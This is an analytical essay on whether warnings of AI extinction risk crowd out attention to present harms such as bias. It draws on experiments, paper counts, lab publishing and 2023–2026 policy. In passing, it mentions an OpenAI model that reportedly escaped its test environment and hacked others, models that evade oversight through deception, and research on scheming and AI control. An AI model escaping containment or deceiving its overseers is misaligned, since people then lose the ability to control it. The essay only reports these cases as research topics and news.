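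The June results do not prove that the effect is zero either. The unadjusted *p* value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in perceived impact. That range is hard to reconcile with a drop of half a point, but it is easily compatible with a drop of a tenth of a point. "No consistent evidence of distraction", which is close to Hoes and Gilardi's wording in their results, describes the findings better than the flat denial in their title.

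### Why random assignment matters

People who read a lot about extinction differ in other ways from people who don't. They may be younger, follow technology more closely or already worry more about everything. If a poll found that they were less worried about bias, it couldn't show whether the reading was the cause.

Randomly assigning participants to read different headlines removes this problem, because each group should then have about the same mix of ages, politics, prior worries and traits nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their answers comes from the headlines or from chance, which can produce only small differences when there are thousands of participants. The control group shows what people would have answered anyway.

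In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, which Soares gave on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. But these people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the rise could reflect the arguments or some pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey suggests that warnings can raise fear of catastrophe. An experiment described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* also found this, with frightening messages raising it most. Kestin and Soares did not ask about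 present harms, so their survey can't show whether concern about those fell.

### Which warnings make people want to act

Expressing concern takes little effort, and campaigners are more interested in what gets people to sign a petition or write to a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaigns agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they want the public to press for AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, and hope that measures such as compulsory testing and independent audits, if made law because of nearer harms, would also help prevent a catastrophe.

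They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. This method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from calling everything important.

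Jobs ranked first of the six and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The ranking does not show that messages about present harms work better than messages about future ones. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a standard worry in AI safety, did better than messages about inequality, a standard worry in AI ethics. None of the six themes was bias or surveillance, and much of the fear about jobs is also about the future. People can picture the harms in the highest-ranked themes happening to themselves or their families, which is how Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result.

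Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, this study had no control group, which limits what it can tell us about distraction. Its scores show only how messages compare with one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still make people more willing to act than no message would. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One line about an AI therapist that left its user doubting reality lowered the average for all the mental health messages. Respondents said which message would be most likely to move them, but were not asked to act. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their jobs often regarded retraining as their own responsibility and did not connect the threat with politics.

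The closest thing to a follow-up in 2026 came from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed having different people read about different AI harms, then measuring their intentions and actions. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports the results of the preregistered trial, which the group ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

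The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, in which case extinction's score of 14 does not mean that people were unmoved by it. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers the whole sample, so it can't be used to tell which harm persuaded them.

Both tests had people weigh or read about one harm at a time, but campaigners may be able to raise present and future harms together. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the story that worked with all the groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model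 that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. These were focus groups, not a randomised trial, but there was no sign that ending with catastrophe made the part about current problems less effective.

No direct replication of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments seems to have appeared. The newer studies mostly compare warnings to find which works best. A weak message about extinction is compatible with either side of the dispute, because it may be too weak to displace people's other worries but may still take front-page space from a more useful story.

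### From readers to institutions

Some people have treated the Zurich experiments as settling the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

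Her caution is warranted, partly because of timing. By February 2024 the pause letter and the extinction statement were months old, and many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably seen coverage of them. If a year of coverage had already reduced concern about present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and the experiment would not have detected it. Years of repeated warnings might also reduce concern in a way that five headlines cannot, or people might get used to them.

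Polls taken over several years could help, but the published accounts conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues describe public concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite the Seismic Foundation's research.

A newspaper that runs a story on extinction may also drop one on wrongful arrests. To test the effect of that substitution, an experiment needs to compare people who read the extinction headlines with people who read about immediate harms instead. Comparing the extinction group with people who read nothing tests whether a warning by itself reduces concern about present harms.

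Ratings also don't have to add up to a fixed total, as shares of a budget do. Suppose someone rates their concern about extinction and algorithmic bias at 8 out of 10 each, then reads a warning and raises extinction to 9 while leaving bias at 8. Hoes and Gilardi's main measures would show no distraction. But if that person ran a foundation and divided $100 million between the two in proportion to the ratings, funding for work on bias would fall from $50 million to about $47 million.

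The experiments weaken the claim that warnings of catastrophe make ordinary readers care less about present harms, at least in the short run. Their largest gap is that few participants are likely to run foundations. They do not test the claims about which stories editors commission, which bills legislators find time for, which grants funders make or which teams managers keep. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes much the same distinction. One of the premises that Swoboda and colleagues identified in the distraction argument is about political leaders, and a survey of the public cannot test it.

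Public opinion could still influence those leaders indirectly, since politicians want votes, but Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that it currently does. Most people rank AI low when asked to compare it with problems such as war or unemployment, and lobbies and institutions largely decide the outcome on issues the public isn't paying attention to.

Politicians may also respond to different messages than the public does. The campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which also reports the 14 out of 100 that extinction received from the British public. The parliamentarians' support does not show that they neglected other issues. To test whether such warnings cause neglect, researchers could show them to a random half of a group of legislative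 staff or grant officers, then ask the whole group to divide a fixed budget or a month of committee time.

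## What the record of published research shows

Writing a research paper takes months, so published papers are better evidence of where researchers put their effort than ratings on a ten-point scale. If alarm about catastrophe had drawn researchers away from present-day harms, the number of papers on bias, privacy and surveillance should have fallen as AI safety papers multiplied, or at least grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

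*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) has the largest count, covering 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the conferences are mainstream ones on machine learning or natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), and supplied 97.5% of the papers. The other three, including FAccT, specialise in ethics and society. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and ignores harm to Black people, but readers who disagree can still use most of their numbers.

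### What counts as a safety paper

Silva and Oduro used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to classify papers because keyword searches work badly here. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. The model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to keep doubtful cases as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 papers. A newer version of the model then judged how central ethics or safety was to each of these. After dropping papers that mentioned either only in passing, they had 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

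They followed the frontier labs' safety frameworks in defining safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work that helps an ordinary image classifier cope with blurred photographs counts as reliability. A study of racial stereotypes in a language model counts as ethics, unless it treats the stereotypes mainly as a safety problem, for example by testing the model's guardrails.

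Other researchers define AI safety more broadly. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a problem for almost any program that learns from examples. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want this work recognised as AI safety, and worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who doubt that risk.

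The counts depend heavily on the definitions used. Silva and Oduro's collection included 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Of these, Silva and Oduro agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but on only 27% of those they called safety. They put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples to a second language model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep in the first stage. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.89. Kappa was only 0.46 on whether ethics or safety was a real goal of the paper. One of the researchers reviewed 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original model in 96. Labeling errors could therefore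 throw the totals off by a fair amount, but they can't explain the growth in safety papers, because the counts from before the second stage rise in the same way.

### Growth in both fields

| | Papers in 2020 | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 318 | 4.6% | 1,213 | 6.0% | 3.8-fold |
| Safety | 34 | 0.5% | 1,282 | 6.4% | 38-fold |
| Both | 352 | 5.1% | 2,495 | 12.4% | 7.1-fold |
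| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 100% | 20,160 | 100% | 2.9-fold |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but ethics also grew faster than the conferences did. If ethics had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 920 ethics papers in 2025 instead of 1,213. In the terms of Häggström's model, safety (*S*) rose by 5.9 percentage points and the total (*T*) by 7.3, so ethics (*E*) rose by 1.4. For these conferences, that rules out the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which every new safety paper replaces an ethics paper.

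Silva and Oduro report that ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at the mainstream conferences in 2025, when safety had 6.4%. The ethics share was still higher than five years earlier. In 2020 the ethics conferences accepted 138 papers, most of them presumably about ethics, which leaves roughly 200 ethics papers among 6,808 at the mainstream conferences, or about 3%. Silva and Oduro's other figures imply that the share rose to nearly 5% in 2023 and 2024 before it dropped. Safety went from 1.5% of all papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025.

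This dip is the best evidence of crowding out in the publication record, but it is weak. It amounts to about 100 to 150 papers, and the number of ethics papers at these conferences still rose. The conferences also accepted thousands more papers on neither subject, so ethics could have lost share to work on making models more capable. Some authors may also have sent their papers to the three ethics conferences instead, which accepted 459 papers in 2025, up from 330 the year before.

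Even if safety did take some of ethics' share, warnings of extinction may not have been the reason. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. The increase followed the open letters, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT, which led far more people to use language models and want to study them. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Researchers who fear catastrophe also work on interpretability, so 28 undercounts the papers motivated by that fear. But many people would have had reason to study how chatbots fail even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

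Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a separate count, based on keywords, of papers at six conferences. From 2024 to 2025, papers on security and safety rose by 23% to 641, while papers on fairness and bias rose by 13% to 462 and papers on privacy by 33% to 248. By Silva and Oduro's figures, the same six conferences grew by about 36%, so on this measure safety and fairness both fell as a share of AI research. The two counts show different longer-term trends. Stanford HAI found that responsible AI, its name for all this work, had stayed near 8% of papers at the four general conferences since 2019, whereas Silva and Oduro found that the combined share of ethics and safety papers more than doubled. Stanford HAI left out the language conferences and included work on explaining how models reach their answers, which may account for some of the difference.

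Conference space was therefore not fixed. Researchers' time, doctoral places and grants are scarcer, and a count of accepted papers provides little evidence of what researchers would otherwise have studied.

### Whose harm the papers discuss

Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of this gap comes from their coding rules. They did not count catastrophe, or "harmful content" in general, as harm to people, so a paper on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent might not be counted. The safety figure changed little as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

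The two fields also rely on different evidence. About 94% of safety papers use automated measurements, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's defences, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Studies with human participants appear in 1% of safety papers and about 10% of ethics papers, and audits appear in 0.4% and 4.9%. A researcher who tests a model only on a set list of questions will not learn that a hospital's staff misread the model's answers, or that the model serves one group of patients worse than another.

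The gap is widest on race. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, 139 appeared at the three small ethics conferences, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definition classifies most research on bias as ethics, so they coded the vocabulary separately. Their strongest examples are papers that found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. The harm was a side effect of making models safer, but the researchers presented it as an ethics issue.

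Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research throughout. But the growth in safety research added almost no work on racial harm. If officials take their advice mainly from safety researchers because there are now more of them, they could hear less about harm to Black people even if ethics researchers publish as much as they would have otherwise. The figures support this complaint about who gets to define "safety" much better than they support the claim that research was lost.

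### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship. They used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from 102,329 conference papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these relevant papers, linking any two who had written one together.

*Homophily* is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measured it as the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same field, and found 83.1%. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%.

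The method produces some of that difference. Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to assign people to a field and to determine who was linked to whom, so when two people write a safety paper together, both move towards the safety label and they add a link within safety. The 83.1% figure also makes the fields look more separate than they are, since 51% of the people in the network had work that matched keywords from both lists.

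Much of the connection between safety and ethics researchers runs through a few well-connected people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appear in 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile.

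But the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration would exist even if the fields weren't divided. As in most sciences, a few people write papers with a great many others. Ethics researchers also look about as distant from one another as from safety researchers. Chains of up to five links connected 15.0% of pairs within ethics, 16.9% of pairs across the two fields, and 23.6% of pairs within safety.

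Even complete separation would not show that one field had taken anything from the other. Dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together, but that isn't evidence that dentistry takes money from heart surgery. Two groups compete when both want the same grant, job or doctoral student, and they may compete hardest when they work side by side. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists four ways ethics and safety researchers deal with each other: radical confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical attempts to bridge the gap. Confrontation would produce few joint papers, but so would disengagement and coexistence, which don't involve a fight.

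A better test of the distraction hypothesis would count how many individual researchers moved from ethics to safety after the spring of 2023, and how many moved the other way. Roytburg and Miller have the names and dates for such a count but did not attempt it. They worry that each field gives governments half the advice they need. They think international reports on AI safety have neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't deal with long-term catastrophe.

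### What companies publish

The claim that AI labs sidelined safety and ethics work is about companies, but conference counts mix company researchers with academics. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they found 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. For most comparisons they split the credit for joint work, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

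On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', but the two groups published on different subjects. Companies increasingly worked on aligning and testing models before release. They studied bias less over time, and Strauss and colleagues say that only academics now study it.

They also searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with risky uses and known problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers matched. The academic share may be low because companies keep the records of how people use their products and outsiders can't see them. The gap was wider on some subjects. Companies produced eight papers on misinformation and universities produced 53, although universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. A keyword search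 will miss some relevant papers, but it should do so for both groups.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and the influence of people who worry about existential risk. The first explanation would support the deprioritisation claim, and the second would support the distraction hypothesis. Paper counts are consistent with both explanations, and also with legal caution, since people could sue a company using its own published evidence that its product discriminates.

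An earlier count gives some support to the commercial explanation. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
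| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may work against their developers | 0 |

The most popular subject, training on human feedback, was also one of the most commercially useful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three subjects from which they had little to gain: safety by design, deliberately misaligned models, and interactions between AI systems. All three matter to people who fear catastrophe, so if companies had chosen their research only to reduce existential risk, they would probably have published more on them.

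In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to estimate safety's share of everything three labs publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

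Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. This surprised Finke, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and Finke suggested that Anthropic's product teams might just have started posting more. One commenter on Finke's post pointed out that the count had missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science, which lowers safety's share of its papers but has no bearing on its work on language models.

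### Why papers are a poor guide to effort

A more basic problem, raised in the same discussion, is that frontier labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but many of them publish safety work. Suppose a lab completes 80 projects on capabilities and 20 on safety, and publishes eight of the capabilities projects and ten of the safety ones. Safety is then 20% of its work and 56% of its papers. If the lab becomes more secretive and publishes only four of the capabilities projects, safety rises to 71% of its papers but is still 20% of its work.

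Labs have become more secretive. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Strauss and colleagues had already noticed signs of a fall in published research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies in general as withholding research they might once have shared.

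Secrecy can make safety's share of research look larger or smaller than it is. According to the report that Nolan cites, the new rules at Google DeepMind made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques and work that could expose weaknesses in products. Holding back techniques makes safety's share look larger, but much of safety and ethics research consists of finding weaknesses, so holding back that work makes the share look smaller. Finke adds that acquaintances who do safety research at Google DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

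Some of the reasons for not publishing are good. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how a safeguard works can help people defeat it. They also mention that researchers may not want to take the trouble to write a paper.

Counts of company research depend on labels as much as counts of conference papers do. Someone who classifies training on human feedback as product development would remove up to 31 of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues found, and could report that the labs did far less safety research while agreeing on all the facts about it. Counting also gives a short post the same weight as a year's work by a large team. Trust-and-safety staff may publish nothing, so a company could halve or double their number without changing its publication record.

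## What governments and funders did

Critics of talk about extinction risk care more about laws and grants than about conference papers. An evidence review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 was an early attempt to use laws and grants to test whether such talk distracts from present harms. Its author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side, complained that people in both camps asserted an answer without looking for evidence.

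### The 2023 evidence review

The review's main test was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which it should have neglected if alarm about extinction had crowded out other worries. Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The author counted this as only weak evidence of crowding out, because a summit suits problems that cross borders.

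The author used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations, controlling for interest in AI generally. Ten of the 14 estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, an ethics group, seemed to rise with interest in existential risk. For each standard deviation rise in interest in existential risk, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. The estimate for Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was also a fall of 0.1, which makes little sense and suggests that an effect of that size is not meaningful. The author acknowledged that other events had probably driven several kinds of search at once.

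Ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the alarm over extinction as before it, with jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. But all three were prominent critics of extinction talk, so people may have followed them for that criticism rather than for their work on present harms. Grants to three ethics organisations did not obviously decline.

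The review's last comparison was with environmentalism, where few people accuse climate campaigners of distracting from air pollution. The author was not persuaded, because hardly any environmentalists worry about present harms while dismissing future ones, whereas many people in AI ethics do. Air pollution also contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so perhaps more people should have complained that climate campaigns distract from it.

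The author concluded that extinction talk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far. That was a reasonable reading of six months of evidence, but President Trump revoked the executive order, the strongest part of that evidence, in January 2025.

### Which harms the official documents cover

| Date | Measure | Present-day harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order 14110 | Discrimination, privacy, fraud, workers' rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade human control |
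| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Acknowledged, mostly left to other bodies | Main agenda |
| 2024 | Colorado AI Act | Discrimination in jobs, housing and health care | Not covered |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2025–26 | Frontier-model laws in California (SB 53), New York and Illinois | Not their subject | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
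| 2025–26 | Companion chatbot laws in California, New York and other states | Self-harm, sexual content involving minors | Not covered |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 act | Discrimination duties removed | Not covered |
| June 2026 | US executive order 14409 | Cybercrime, but not discrimination | Voluntary tests of models' hacking ability |
| July 2026 | EU amends its AI Act | High-risk duties delayed, sexual deepfakes banned | Duties for general-purpose models not delayed |

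In 2023 governments tried to address both present harms and the risks of more powerful models. The US executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) set out eight principles, which included supporting workers and protecting civil rights, consumers and privacy. It also defined a class of powerful models that might help people make weapons or evade human oversight through deception.

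Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important", but agreed on an agenda about the most capable models. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, argued for a wider definition of AI safety in a speech at the American embassy in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She said AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and asked whether it was not "existential" for a family when biased facial recognition put a young father in prison.

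Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, thought this was smart politics but had a hidden drawback. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argued that officials who treat every harm as a safety problem tend to choose audits, standards and reporting rules, and are then less likely to ask whether employers should be watching their workers so closely in the first place. Chen compared this with the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". According to one historian, that promise produced better-run police forces but did not address the state's own violence. Chen's objection applies even to a law that mentions every harm, so it cannot be settled by a table of the topics covered.

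The European record looks more like distraction. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the amendments followed on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the main group of high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The EU's AI Office kept its original start date of August 2026 for enforcing the duties for general-purpose models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website.

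But the same amendments banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. They also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These additions suggest that the legislature was not distracted from present harms.

### What American states chose to regulate

American states offer a better test than Congress because they have passed far more AI laws. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 8.3% of bills concerned AI safety and frontier models, while 21.3% concerned employment and high-risk automated decisions. The gap between present and future harms was wider among laws that passed. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new laws in 2025. Of these, 67 restricted deepfakes, and two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, dealt with catastrophic risk from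 frontier models.

States enacted 109 more AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Fourteen of them regulated companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or partner, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. At that point, only Illinois was close to adding a frontier-model law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since enacted one, bringing the national total of such laws to three.

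Over the same months, Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado retreated furthest. Its 2024 act had required companies to take care that their systems did not discriminate when making important decisions about people. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the replacement removed that duty, along with requirements for risk management, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. People still have a right to be told about such decisions and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider them.

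Laws on deepfakes and chatbots multiplied, which suggests that talk of extinction did not crowd out present harms in general. Republicans and Democrats both want to protect children from chatbots, while discrimination has become a partisan subject. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to worries about overregulation, which it connects with the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the delay in Europe. These causes have little to do with extinction.

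The collapse was also only partial. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* describes new employment laws that require companies to prevent discrimination. In September, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes as a bill to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

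Warnings of extinction were again in the news in autumn 2026, which made it a particularly good time to check whether they crowded out action on present harms. That October, New York's governor signed a law against chatbots that flatter children, encourage secrecy or pretend to be real people. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, described the signing as coming amid growing warnings about existential risk. The same month, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults. The warnings did not stop these measures and may have helped them, though the measures may already have been on their way.

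Companies' behaviour gives some support to the suspicion that they prefer rules about catastrophe. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, but his company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's original law. CFO Dive reports that xAI objected particularly to the duty to avoid discrimination. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier frontier bills, endorsed the one in Illinois, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. But OpenAI also accepted a burden by endorsing it, because the law will require outside audits of OpenAI's own models from 2028.

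### The safety institutes change their names

Critics have better evidence from the official bodies with "safety" in their names. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study weapons and loss of control, and Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that it also focused partly on bias and misinformation. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team on criminal misuse of AI, including child sexual abuse images.

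Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the institute had little work on bias to lose. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to the people misusing them. The institute therefore gave up bias, which mattered to AI ethics, but kept the risks from models themselves, which matter most to AI safety.

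People in both communities objected. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned". On the safety side, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", because "security" usually implies an attacker and a faulty machine can do damage without one. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared that superficial checks would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready.

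The American changes went further. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent its outside partners a new research agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reproduces the details, which *Wired* obtained. The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of partners. NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

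In June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the department directed the centre towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement did not mention discrimination or loss of control, although it did include testing foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour.

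Some of the old work survived. A government taskforce that tests models for national-security risks had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST even returned to bias in a small way. When it removed "safety" from the name of its industry consortium in 2026, it planned six working groups, one of them on the bias and limitations of generative tools. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that the consortium has never published records of its meetings or achievements, so the planned group may not accomplish much.

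### Fear of extinction, or a turn against regulation?

Most of the officials behind these changes seemed unafraid of extinction from AI, which suggests that this fear did not cause them. Days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation at an AI summit in Paris, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with what he considered left-wing bias. The White House also planned to remove diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI risk, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). NIST dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in the same document for its partners, which is hard to explain as a victory of one over the other.

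Federal efforts to override state laws threatened AI safety at least as much as AI ethics. A White House framework from March 2026, described in Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), would stop states from regulating AI development through laws like SB 53. States would keep their powers over consumer protection and discrimination. A draft bill in June proposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development.

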